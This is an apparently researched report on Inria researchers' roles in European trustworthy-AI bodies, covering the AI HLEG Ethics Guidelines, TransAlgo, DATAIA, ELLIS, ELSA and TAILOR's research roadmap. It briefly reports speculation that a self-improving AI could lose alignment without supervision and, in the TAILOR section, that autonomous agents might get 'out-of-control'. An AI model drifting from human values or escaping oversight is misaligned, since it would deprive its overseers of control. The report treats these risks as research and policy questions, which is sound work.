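# Inria researchers in European bodies and networks on trustworthy AI

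## Inria and European AI policy before June 2018

Inria is France's national public research institute for digital science and technology. Its researchers have taken part in several European bodies that deal with "trustworthy AI", the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The most prominent of these researchers is Nozha Boujemaa, a computer scientist who was vice-chair of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), the 52 experts who advised the European Commission from June 2018 to July 2020. Others worked in ELLIS and TAILOR, two European research networks. The most recent development concerns the advisory bodies of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

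Without knowing how Inria is organized, it is hard to tell how much of this was Inria's own work and how much was the work of individuals who held posts there.

### A national institute made of shared teams

Inria is legally a "public scientific and technological establishment", the form that France gives to its permanent research bodies. It was founded in 1967 and reports to the ministries for research and industry. In a 2024 evaluation, Hcéres, the French agency that evaluates public research, reported that Inria had a head office at Rocquencourt, near Paris, nine research centres (Bordeaux, Grenoble, Lille, Lyon, Nancy, Paris, Rennes, Saclay and Sophia-Antipolis) and three smaller branches. Hcéres had counted eight centres in its previous evaluation.

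Inria's working unit is the project team, which it creates for four years and can renew. It runs most teams jointly with universities, engineering schools, other research bodies or companies. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists 220 teams and more than 3,800 scientists, figures that date from 2024 or later. Because most teams are joint, the 3,800 figure is not a count of Inria employees.

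Inria shares whole laboratories as well as single teams. Hcéres recorded in a separate evaluation that the computer science laboratory of the École normale supérieure in Paris belongs jointly to the school, the national research centre CNRS and Inria. A programme or press release can therefore correctly list a researcher there under any of the three names.

Roberto Di Cosmo has two affiliations. In the *Le Monde* article *Software Heritage et Scikit-learn, ou la « bibliothèque d’Alexandrie » du code source*, Caulier (2025) described him as a professor of computer science on secondment to Inria. He directs Software Heritage, an archive of publicly available source code that Inria launched in 2016. Because his professorship is a university rank, a list of experts could correctly name only his university and omit Inria.

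"An Inria researcher" may be an Inria employee, someone on loan to Inria, or a joint-team member paid by another institution. A seat on a European body may have belonged to Inria itself or only to the individual researcher.

### TransAlgo, DATAIA and the Big Data Value Association

Inria was working on accountable algorithms before the Commission had an AI strategy, and part of that work goes back to a request from the French government. In October 2015 the minister for digital affairs asked for advice on regulating the algorithms that filter, rank, recommend and score web content. Two state engineers, Pavel and Serris (2016), advised against a new set of rules for algorithms in *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus*. They argued that the state lacked the ability to test algorithms.

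A company ranked tourist establishments with a proprietary algorithm based on users' contributions, and people in the trade complained that the ranking was opaque and did not match what they knew of the business. Inspectors from the DGCCRF, the French consumer protection and fraud office, took a sample of establishments, collected all the public input data and applied the company's announced criteria. Where a criterion was vague, they tried several definitions and weights. None of the resulting rankings matched the one on the site. In the legal dispute, the company replied that the algorithm also took the age of reviews into account and calculated to 16 decimal places. The inspectors had shown that something was wrong but could not show what, so they could bring a case for misleading commercial practice only by adding the other evidence from their inquiry.

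Pavel and Serris therefore proposed a collaborative scientific platform, led by academics and publicly funded, to develop and share testing tools. The tools would trace the data going into and out of an algorithm, test its behaviour on a large enough scale to learn what it really does, and show how good its results are. The platform would begin as a portal for existing tools and might later become a software platform. Public authorities, academics, companies and citizens' associations would steer it together. Inria told the two engineers that a related bid had just been submitted for a research institute on data, "values and ethics", under the name I2-DRIVE.

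TransAlgo, which Inria led, looks very much like this proposal put into practice. Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018), in *L’IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?*, linked it to France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which placed transparency duties on algorithms in public administration. They described a collaborative platform that would archive the tools of five working groups, on these subjects:

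- ranking engines and recommender systems
- machine learning, including robustness to bias, reproducibility and explanation
- data protection and control over how data are used
- measurement of communication networks
- influence and disinformation, including imitation of faces and voices, nudging and fact-checking

Boujemaa headed the project. In *Algorithms to keep other algorithms in line!*, an interview published by the telecoms company Orange, she said its ultimate aim was algorithms that can audit other algorithms. She also wanted designers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the start, which she called being "accountable-by-design". She gave the example of a driver following a satnav, who cannot tell whether the suggested route is the fastest or one that leads past places with a commercial interest in the traffic.

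It is much less clear what TransAlgo delivered. In December 2017 CNIL, the French data protection authority, described it in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?*, its report on the ethics of algorithms, as a project intended to stimulate work in the field by building a scientific platform. A year later Besse and colleagues still wrote that the platform "would" archive tools. Neither passage mentions a finished tool or an audit carried out with one. On this evidence, TransAlgo gave Inria, and Boujemaa in particular, a research agenda and a public position on algorithmic transparency before June 2018, but it doesn't show that France had a working service for auditing algorithms by then.

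DATAIA, an institute for data science, artificial intelligence and society, is better documented. It came out of the French national research agency's 2017 competition for "convergence institutes", which apply several disciplines to one subject. I2-DRIVE had been a bid for an institute of the same type, on much the same theme and also backed by Inria, so it was probably an earlier version of DATAIA. According to Institut DATAIA's *Les Experts Institut Data IA* (2018), a press document, Inria's Saclay centre ran the institute, which started with more than 130 researchers and lecturers from 14 institutions. The same document lists Boujemaa as research director at Inria, director of DATAIA and head of TransAlgo.

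CentraleSupélec, the engineering school that hosted the official launch of DATAIA, described the institute's purpose in *Inauguration of the DATAIA convergence institute*. DATAIA was meant to gather large-scale multidisciplinary expertise on data science and its social and economic consequences, and to strengthen relations between universities and industry. This made it a coordinating body, and most of the people it coordinated already had another employer.

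When Boujemaa directed DATAIA in the spring of 2018, the institute was about a year old and much smaller than it was by April 2025, when Université Paris-Saclay (2025) counted over 800 DATAIA researchers in 47 laboratories. According to the university, DATAIA was first under bodies of the university's predecessor, a federation of institutions, and of the Institut polytechnique de Paris, and later became fully part of the university.

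According to a CV published by the French AI school aivancity, Boujemaa also sat on the board of the Big Data Value Association (BDVA) from 2015 to 2019. From 2014, BDVA, an association of companies and research organisations, was the Commission's private partner in a public-private partnership on big data. The EU contributed research money, BDVA's members undertook to invest as well, and BDVA drew up research priorities to recommend to the Commission. Through its board, companies and laboratories dealt with Commission officials on research funding well before the Commission turned to AI ethics. It is unclear from the CV whether Boujemaa represented Inria on the board. There is no evidence that the seat led to her later appointment, though it would have made her name familiar in Brussels.

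### The Commission's strategy of April 2018

The European Commission set out the EU's plan for AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), published on 25 April. Two weeks earlier, 24 member states and Norway had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and France had presented its national strategy in late March. The Commission's plan had three aims, usually known as the three pillars.

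The first was to strengthen Europe's technological and industrial capacity and get more firms and public services to use AI. The Commission was worried about Europe's low investment. It estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It promised to raise AI spending under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme of the time, by around 70%, to about €1.5 billion by the end of 2020. It also set a target of at least €20 billion in combined public and private investment by the same date.

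The second pillar was to prepare for social and economic change, mainly through education, retraining for workers whose jobs AI might automate, and labour market studies.

The third was "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". The Commission relied heavily on laws that already existed or would soon apply, above all the General Data Protection Regulation, due to take effect a month later. It promised guidance on product liability and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules, both by mid-2019. It also promised to support research on explainable AI and a pilot project on "algorithmic awareness". As a first step on ethics, it planned to have draft guidelines by the end of 2018, covering the future of work, fairness, safety, security, social inclusion and algorithmic transparency. The Commission expected self-regulation to provide a first set of benchmarks, and left open the option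 of revising the law.

TransAlgo covered several of these subjects too, which is a reason to expect an Inria specialist to be useful to the Commission. I would be wary of reading more into the overlap.

Concern about opaque algorithms was widely shared by 2018. Pavel and Serris had already described a technology research office at the US Federal Trade Commission, and CNIL pointed to a new laboratory for algorithmic accountability in Germany.

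The Commission needed an expert group largely because of its deadline. It wanted draft guidelines within about eight months, with contributions from companies, consumer organisations, trade unions and other civil society bodies. To involve them, it announced the European AI Alliance, a broad platform due to open by July 2018, and a footnote to the announcement linked to a call for a high-level expert group. A small group is needed to turn the opinions collected in an open forum into an agreed text. FE News' *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on #AI strategy* describes a division of labour that fits this reading. The 52 experts, whom the Commission appointed after an open selection, would steer the Alliance, gather its participants' views, propose the ethics guidelines and advise on longer-term policy.

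### Four kinds of body

The AI HLEG was one of four kinds of body linked to Inria, and a seat meant something different in each.

| Kind of body | Who appoints the members | Whom they speak for | Who pays | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary expert group (AI HLEG) | The Commission | Themselves or an organisation, depending on the appointment | Mostly their employers | Advice, which the Commission is free to ignore |
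| EU-funded research network (TAILOR) | Partner laboratories choose their own staff | Their laboratory | The EU, through a grant | Control over the network's research, none over policy |
| Scientists' association (ELLIS) | Fellow scientists | Themselves | Host institutions, donors and grants | No official power |
| Advisory body created by law (AI Act) | The Commission, under conditions in the law | Themselves or a stakeholder group, depending on the body | Employers, with some public money | Advice with a legal basis |

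Even the bodies under the AI Act only advise, so the difference in power between them and a temporary expert group is smaller than it may seem. The law does make them more permanent. The Commission can let a temporary group lapse when its mandate ends, but an advisory body with its own article in a regulation lasts until legislators change the text. A research network doesn't have this legal protection, but it has a budget and can pay people to do the work, which an expert group generally can't.

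BDVA does not fit well into any of the four rows because its members were organisations, many of them companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, and its influence came from its partnership with the Commission.

The question of whom members represented arose as soon as the AI HLEG was formed. FE News announced Boujemaa's membership, describing her as "an academic from Université Paris-Saclay" and the director of that university's data and AI institute. The article doesn't mention Inria, where Boujemaa was a research director and whose Saclay centre was running the institute.

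## Nozha Boujemaa and the Ethics Guidelines, 2018 to 2020

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists Boujemaa as vice-chair, with the affiliation "Inria & BVDA", a misprint for BDVA. Nobody else on the member list has an Inria affiliation. This doesn't prove that Inria held a seat of its own, because every member has a similar entry, including Françoise Soulié Fogelman, who is listed just as "AI Consultant".

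### Two texts and two vice-chairs

The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI systems, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and member states. Boujemaa coordinated the guidelines, and the other vice-chair, Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, coordinated the recommendations. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman who had worked at Nokia, chaired the group.

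Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, published an account of the drafting in her own name, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She wrote that the Commission chose experts from 28 countries, 44% of them women, and deliberately mixed academics, companies and civil society bodies. The group had six months to produce draft guidelines and three more to revise them, while also preparing its recommendations. Smuha considered this very short for such a large group, and members also complained about it.

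The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, though nobody did so over the guidelines.

Critics objected to the mix of members. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies and 26, half the group, including those from industry associations. They found only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told them that industry dominated it too much and that it had no academic specialist in data protection.

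### What Boujemaa did

The group met nine times before it adopted the guidelines. Boujemaa was vice-chair for the first six meetings, from 28 June 2018 to 22–23 January 2019. The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and then opened a six-week public consultation, so her term covered the writing of the draft and most or all of the consultation. She was no longer vice-chair for the last three meetings, in February and March, when the group finished revising the draft.

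The final Guidelines of 8 April 2019 do not list Boujemaa as a member. According to a note in the text, her vice-chairmanship ended on 1 February 2019 and she contributed to the content. None of the nine rapporteurs named in the text, the members responsible for drafting, came from Inria.

Neither the note nor her CV gives a reason for her departure. According to the CV on aivancity's site, she became chief science and innovation officer of Median Technologies, a medical imaging company, in 2019, the same year her posts at DATAIA and BDVA ended. The CV gives only years, so she may have changed jobs before or after she left the group. It still describes her as a research director at Inria, which suggests that she kept her rank there.

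Her biography on the OECD's AI website, *Nozha Boujemaa*, states that she "led the development" of the Guidelines as vice-chair, which is a stronger claim than the Guidelines make. This is reasonable for the period up to the December draft, if "led" means that she organised the work of the people writing it. It is too strong for the final version, which other people completed after she had gone, and it could wrongly suggest that she was the main author.

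Some of the draft resembles her earlier work. The group listed "equity-by-design", the repeatability of algorithms and robustness to bias among the subjects that needed more research, and all three are close to the agenda of her TransAlgo project at Inria. The draft also has a passage on auditability. But other members worked in the same field, including Raja Chatila, who came from an initiative of the engineering association IEEE on the ethics of autonomous systems. The resemblance is weak evidence of her influence, because the group issued the draft as a joint text and did not identify who wrote which passage.

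Boujemaa was also in an OECD expert group on AI in 2018 and 2019. The OECD published its own AI principles in May 2019, a month after the Guidelines, and 42 countries adopted them. The principles also used the term "trustworthy AI". Smuha was not surprised by the similarity, because several experts sat in both groups and the Commission was a member of the OECD one. Through shared experts such as Boujemaa, the European wording could spread well beyond the EU.

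Accounts of her exact OECD role differ. She co-chaired the group on the principles according to aivancity, but according to her OECD biography she "coordinated" that work and co-chaired a working group on how to implement trustworthy AI. The biography is probably the better source on the OECD's own committees. She was later responsible for digital ethics at IKEA's retail business and then became digital trust officer at the sports retailer Decathlon, according to the same biography.

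### From the draft to the final text

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and many of them thought the group had mixed up ethics and law. In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that covered fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles together. A company could read this to mean that obeying the law was one more ethical choice. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and the final version has three components, which are that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

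The group also cut its ethical principles from five to four. It had taken the original five from AI4People, a project whose authors included four of the group's members (Chatila, Virginia Dignum, Luciano Floridi and Francesca Rossi). Four of the five came from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. AI4People had added explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and hold someone responsible for it. The final text keeps respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It drops beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, which Smuha counted among the most controversial points in the group.

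Below the principles, the guidelines list the requirements that developers' systems should meet. The draft had ten and the final text has seven, but the group dropped almost nothing. It merged eight of the old requirements into four, kept two and added one on society and the environment. The descriptions in the table follow the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

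| Final requirement | Draft requirements it replaced | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy | People can make informed decisions and can oversee the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Security, accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Data protection, good-quality data and controlled access |
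| Transparency | Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, and openness about what the system is and can do |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | No unfair bias, and access for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Attention to society, future generations and other living beings |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, audits and redress |

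Commenters also asked what to do when two requirements conflict. The draft had offered little more than advice to document such trade-offs. In the final text, the group added that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and nobody may balance them against other goals. The group also wrote that if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form.

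In December the group announced that companies and other organisations would be able to formally endorse the Guidelines through a mechanism to be set out in the final version. In the final version, the group instead announced a pilot of the assessment list. This was arguably an improvement, because an endorsement scheme would have produced a public list of signatories but little evidence of what they had changed. However, the pilot left the Guidelines without any public commitment that an outsider could hold a company to.

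### Transparency, from principle to checklist

Transparency was the subject closest to Boujemaa's work, and it also shows how the Guidelines turn a general principle into a question a developer can answer.

The group derived the requirement of transparency from the principle of explicability. In the draft, it explained that people with different levels of expertise should be able to understand an AI system, that auditors should be able to examine it, and that its developers should be open about their intentions. In the final text, transparency has three parts. Traceability means keeping a record of the data and of how the system reached its decisions. Explainability means giving the people concerned an explanation they can follow. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.

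The checklist then turns the requirement into questions. One in the draft is "Is a traceability mechanism in place to make my AI system auditable?" For a system that learns from data, the developer should document how the training and test data were gathered and selected and whether they included personal data. The developer should also record the system's decisions and those it would have made in other cases, such as for other subgroups.

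Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans and uses it to approve or refuse new applicants. To answer the checklist, the bank would have to write down which past loans it used, which it left out and why, how it tested the model, and whether similar applicants from different groups get the same result. This record would be very useful to an auditor. The French inspectors who failed to reproduce a company's ranking of tourist establishments had the public data but not the full method.

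But the bank could fill in the whole file and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected her. The group acknowledged in the draft that traceability can't always show why a system reached a decision, though it can show how the decision came about, and called explanation "an open challenge" for neural networks. Sabine Köszegi, a member from TU Wien, told Klöver and Fanta that the work had above all shown the need for more research on explainability. In the final text, the group nevertheless wrote that people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a decisive effect on their lives. The record-keeping the Guidelines asked for was realistic, but researchers could not yet reliably provide such explanations.

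### Long-term risks

The draft has a short passage headed "Potential longer-term concerns", which opens with a warning that members could not agree on it. It mentions three possibilities:

- artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that have subjective experience
- artificial moral agents, which would form moral judgments of their own and act on them
- artificial general intelligence that improves itself repeatedly without supervision

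The group wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but could be very harmful, and recommended devoting resources to reducing the uncertainty. In footnotes, it explained that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, and that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in.

According to Smuha, members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks in general deserved attention, but they disagreed about whether these scenarios were real risks. Klöver and Fanta reported that Dignum and Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The final text names the scenarios only in a footnote, which states that many members find them unrealistic.

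Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the rapporteurs, had argued for the longer passage. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped with some of the drafting. Häggström (2019) wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of their joint work reached the final version and that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

### Metzinger's red lines

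Metzinger's best-known complaint concerned uses of AI that were already possible. He and Urs Bergmann, a member from the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list. The examples Klöver and Fanta give are research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

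Metzinger published his criticism, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, the day after the Guidelines came out. In his account, Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. Three of the lines were dropped, and the rest became "critical concerns". On 19 March 2019, the second day of the group's last meeting, Metzinger (2019) had already written on a slide for an event at the European Parliament, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

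The December draft already has a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI", and it contains no red lines. At least the name change therefore happened while Boujemaa was coordinating the Guidelines. Her position on it is unknown, and Metzinger attributed the first request to the chair.

Metzinger called the outcome "ethics washing", meaning that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent binding laws. He thought governments sometimes did the same. He told Times Higher Education, in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), that universities should take the debate "out of the hands of the industry". In a passage reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He still considered the Guidelines the best text on the subject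 in the world.

Other members rejected his account. Pachl had named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, as one of the people mainly responsible for removing the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl replied in Wired's *Como las Empresas de Tecnología están configurando las reglas* that the group's work had been balanced and did not favour industry.

Smuha offered a fuller defence. She argued that no set of members could impose its views on the others because the group worked by consensus, and that the most disputed points often did not split industry from everyone else. The quarrel over long-term risks supports her second point, since the two members who reportedly threatened to leave were academics. Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a company.

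Her argument from consensus is weaker. Consensus makes it hard to force a sentence into a text, but Metzinger was complaining about sentences that other members had kept out, which consensus makes easy. The rules allowed a vote as a last resort, but with half the group from industry, he could hardly have counted on winning it.

Smuha replied to criticism that the Guidelines were voluntary by saying that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and that an expert group has no power to make law. She also pointed to the group's second text, from June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines. In it, the same experts advised the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory traceability and audits for AI systems with a significant impact on people. That advice makes it hard to see the Guidelines as an attempt to prevent regulation.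 They may still have delayed it, since the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish them, but the EU later passed the AI Act.

Metzinger's narrower claim, that nothing in the Guidelines is non-negotiable, is more accurate, though not quite right given the sentence on absolute rights. But a company that reads that human dignity is absolute must still decide for itself whether its facial recognition product violates it. A red line would have settled that question, but the group removed the red lines.

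By 2020 some of the group's ethicists were more annoyed with the Commission than with industry. After the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February, two of them complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

### The pilot and ALTAI

The group had planned to test the assessment list before releasing it. The draft named four test cases: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. By spring 2019 there was no time for this, and members were reluctant to publish an untested list. They proposed that the Commission run a pilot after publication, which gave them until 2020 to revise the list.

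The pilot opened on 26 June 2019 and closed on 1 December. Organisations could fill in an online survey or send comments through the European AI Alliance, and some gave longer interviews. More than 350 took part, according to the European Commission. Meanwhile, the Commission extended the group's mandate by a year.

On 17 July 2020 the group presented the revised list as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) describes it as a tool to help developers and deployers put the seven requirements into practice. It came out as a document and a prototype website. The group's mandate ended the same month, with ALTAI and a paper on how the policy recommendations might apply to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

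ALTAI is a self-assessment, and neither the Commission nor anyone else has to check an organisation's answers. The pilot tested whether organisations could use the questions, but it was not designed to measure whether their AI systems became safer or fairer.

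## Inria in the ELLIS and TAILOR research networks, 2018 to 2025

Machine-learning researchers founded the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) at a conference in Montreal on 6 December 2018, twelve days before the expert group published its draft guidelines. Cordelia Schmid, a computer vision researcher at Inria, was among the founders. ELLIS (2018) announced plans for a research network, a Europe-wide doctoral programme and a contact point for industry. Companies including Audi, Bosch, Amazon, Facebook and Google had agreed to support it.

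### ELLIS and its Paris unit

ELLIS is an association, although its name stands for European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. Its members keep their jobs at universities and research institutes. ELLIS (2021) described the association as having three parts: research programmes run by its fellows, a programme for doctoral students and postdocs, and local sites, now called units.

ELLIS covers machine learning in general. Its founders pointed to progress in computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation, and did not make safety a separate aim. An ELLIS title is therefore not evidence that an Inria researcher works on trustworthy AI.

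Paris joined ELLIS on 15 September 2020 as the first unit in France. According to CNRS's *Paris rejoint le réseau européen ELLIS* (2020), the unit's scientists came from four universities and two national research bodies, CNRS and Inria. The unit also drew on three AI institutes in the Paris region, including DATAIA, which Boujemaa had directed. The unit's director is Gabriel Peyré, whose ELLIS profile, *Gabriel Peyré*, lists him as affiliated with CNRS and the École normale supérieure. The unit says it helps researchers and students at different institutions collaborate, with a particular interest in AI and the digital humanities.

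At least two Inria researchers hold posts in ELLIS. Francis Bach, of Inria and the École normale supérieure, is a Fellow and Program Director, according to the ELLIS profile *Francis Bach*. Program Directors help the board carry out its strategy. Julien Mairal, of Inria and Université Grenoble Alpes, is listed as a Fellow in the ELLIS profile *Julien Mairal*. Neither profile gives a start date for these roles.

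Inria is less represented in the association's leadership. ELLIS (2025) introduced a board of nine, elected for two years, and none of them has an Inria affiliation. The only member from a French institution is Florence d'Alché-Buc of Télécom Paris.

### Safety research in ELSA

The clearest link between ELLIS, Inria and AI safety is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded network of excellence that began in September 2022 and builds on ELLIS. Inria is one of its 26 founding members. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) lists it under an older English name, "National Institute for Research in Computer Science and Automation". The EU provided about €7.5 million, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland another €2.5 million.

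ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) sets out three "grand challenges", starting from the expert group's idea of trustworthy AI. The first is technical robustness, including certificates. For a model that recognises traffic signs, a certificate might be a mathematical proof that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the answer. Such a proof covers only the kind of attack the researchers defined beforehand, so ELSA's members wanted every project to start with a precise description of the threats.

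The second challenge is to let several parties train a model together without exposing personal data. For instance, hospitals could train a joint model while each kept its own patient records. The third is human oversight, for which the members wanted legal and ethical research as well as more transparent models.

Engel (2025) reported in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* that more than 220 papers had acknowledged ELSA by June 2025. The network had also given twelve start-ups and small companies €60,000 each, and the Commission had extended it by a year. Its researchers also advised the EU's AI Office. In *ELSA*, Angelov (2026) listed an expert study on how to implement the AI Act's transparency duties and a panel on "loss of control" at an AI Office workshop.

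Inria's membership is well documented, but the paper count and the list of policy work cover the whole consortium and do not show what Inria's researchers did.

### TAILOR and its premise

Inria has a much more specific role in TAILOR, a network on the foundations of trustworthy AI. Linköping, Fredrik Heintz's university, coordinated the network, which began in September 2020, two years before ELSA. *H2020 project TAILOR to build a European network of excellence in AI*, an announcement by the French partner laboratory CRIL, credits CLAIRE (the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe) with setting up the project and puts the number of partners at 55.

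Eighteen months after it began, the project had 54 partners from 20 countries, and around 100 other laboratories had joined the wider network. A larger EU programme funded the project. According to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*, the Commission has invested more than €100 million in nine such networks.

TAILOR's founders believed that trustworthy AI must combine learning (finding patterns in data), optimisation (searching for the best solution within given limits) and reasoning (drawing conclusions from facts and rules).

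Suppose a hospital wants to schedule its operations. A learned model can estimate from past cases how long each operation will take. Written rules can specify which staff may perform each one, and an optimiser can then look for the timetable that wastes the least theatre time. If a surgeon asks why the system moved her patient to Friday, the hospital can find a reason in the rules and limits that it could not find in the learned model.

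The University of Freiburg, another partner, explained that reasoning systems are easier to understand, but that the knowledge they need is hard to represent and even harder to acquire. The main argument for combining learning with reasoning is that learning can supply some of this knowledge.

The project's official description, CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, goes further and calls this integration "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness. This strong claim is more convincing for some properties than for others. Readable rules make a system easier to explain, but they do little to stop it from leaking personal data.

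ELLIS's founders emphasized machine learning, especially deep neural networks, while TAILOR's roadmap criticizes the "false impression that AI is just learning". Inria had links to both sides. *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a CORDIS report on the coordination project VISION, connects the institute to both CLAIRE and ELLIS. These links don't amount to an Inria position on the question, since an institute of its size can include researchers with both views.

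### How Inria and Bologna wrote the roadmap

Inria led the work package that produced TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, a plan for research on trustworthy AI from 2022 to 2030. The University of Bologna led the package's writing task. AI on Demand's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) credits the first draft mainly to Michela Milano of Bologna and Marc Schoenauer of Inria. Many other TAILOR researchers supplied material, but this attribution is much firmer than any that links Boujemaa to the Ethics Guidelines.

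The authors first read existing research agendas, then sent a questionnaire to an extended editorial board that included the leaders of TAILOR's research and innovation work packages. They got back too little to build a complete roadmap.

The TAILOR roadmap drew on workshops. One work package, on how AI agents decide what to do, held a three-hour meeting on 20 July 2021. According to the programme in TAILOR's *Roadmap workshop*, an invited speaker had the first hour, Schoenauer presented the roadmap in the next half-hour, and participants then had half an hour in small groups and an hour of general discussion. For the needs of industry and public services, the roadmap drew on three larger workshops, on the public sector, transport and healthcare.

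More than 80 people attended a workshop on the first draft in February 2022, and the authors made several improvements afterwards. In June TAILOR asked for more comments, but only from organisations in its own network, and other networks would have to wait for version 2. The first version therefore mainly reflects the views of TAILOR's own researchers, whereas the expert group had invited anyone to comment on its draft guidelines.

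### Six dimensions of trustworthiness

The authors started from the Guidelines' seven requirements but arranged the research under six headings, which they called dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of the research the roadmap calls for |
| --- | --- |
| Explainability | Models that people can understand, and better explanations of those they can't |
| Safety and robustness | Proofs that a system meets its specification, and estimates of how often and when it may fail |
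| Fairness, equity and justice | Audits that look for the causes of unequal treatment, and fairness built into the design |
| Accountability and reproducibility | Ways to trace harm to the people responsible, and results that other researchers can reproduce |
| Respect for privacy | Automatic detection of privacy risks, and anonymisation that withstands attacks |
| Sustainability | Lower energy use and carbon emissions |

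The dimensions can conflict. For example, adding noise to personal data protects privacy but may make a model less accurate, less fair or harder to interpret. The paper calls for researchers to measure these effects instead of treating each dimension separately.

Human agency and oversight, the first of the seven requirements, is covered in a later chapter on agents that decide for themselves how to act, not under its own heading. The authors warned that such an agent might get "out-of-control" and proposed research on "adjustable autonomy". A robot that can't press a lift button would ask a person for help, and a more advanced agent would also ask when it considered a decision questionable or unethical. This could only work if the agent recognised the problem.

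For every dimension, the authors wanted methods for three tasks:

- assessing whether an existing system complies with the guidelines
- repairing it if it does not
- designing a new system that complies from the start

These methods would fill a gap in ALTAI, the expert group's checklist, because developers have no agreed way to measure the answers to many of its questions.

### Explainability as an example

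The roadmap's material on explainability fits the three tasks well, although the roadmap does not cover them separately for each dimension. The earlier example of the bank whose lending model rejected an applicant but could not produce an explanation for her illustrates this.

To assess the system, the bank needs a way to judge its explanations. Possible measures include fidelity (how closely an explanation matches what the model does) and stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations). The authors listed these and several others, but they regarded standards for measuring how well people understand an explanation as an open problem.

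To repair the system, the bank can keep the model and add explanations afterwards. It might train a simpler model, such as a short set of rules, to imitate the entire original. Or it might explain one decision at a time, for instance by finding a small change that would have reversed it. The applicant might then learn that the model would have approved her loan if her income had been €200 a month higher. Both kinds of explanation are reconstructions and can be wrong about how the model works.

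If the bank designs a new system instead, it can choose a model that people can read directly, though that model might predict repayment less accurately. The paper called for models that are both accurate and interpretable, and described this as an ambitious challenge.

Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to the applicant if the model has learned only a correlation, because she needs to know the cause. Suppose people with a landline repay more often because they tend to be older and more settled. The bank could truthfully tell her that having no landline counted against her, but getting one wouldn't make her a better borrower.

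The authors therefore wanted better methods for learning causes from data. They said existing methods struggle with thousands of variables and have trouble detecting hidden confounders. A confounder is a factor that influences two others and makes them look directly connected, as age does here.

How much to explain also depends on who receives the explanation. An auditor needs more detail than the applicant, and a loan officer has to know which details she can safely ignore. The authors wanted explanations that adapt to each of these people while remaining correct.

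The first version was a good survey of what researchers could not yet do, but it was less useful as a plan because it left detailed priorities and timing to the second version.

### The results after 18 months

By the end of February 2022, TAILOR had produced more than 100 scientific articles, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. More than 50 were "A-level", and more than 14 were collaborations between two or more partners.

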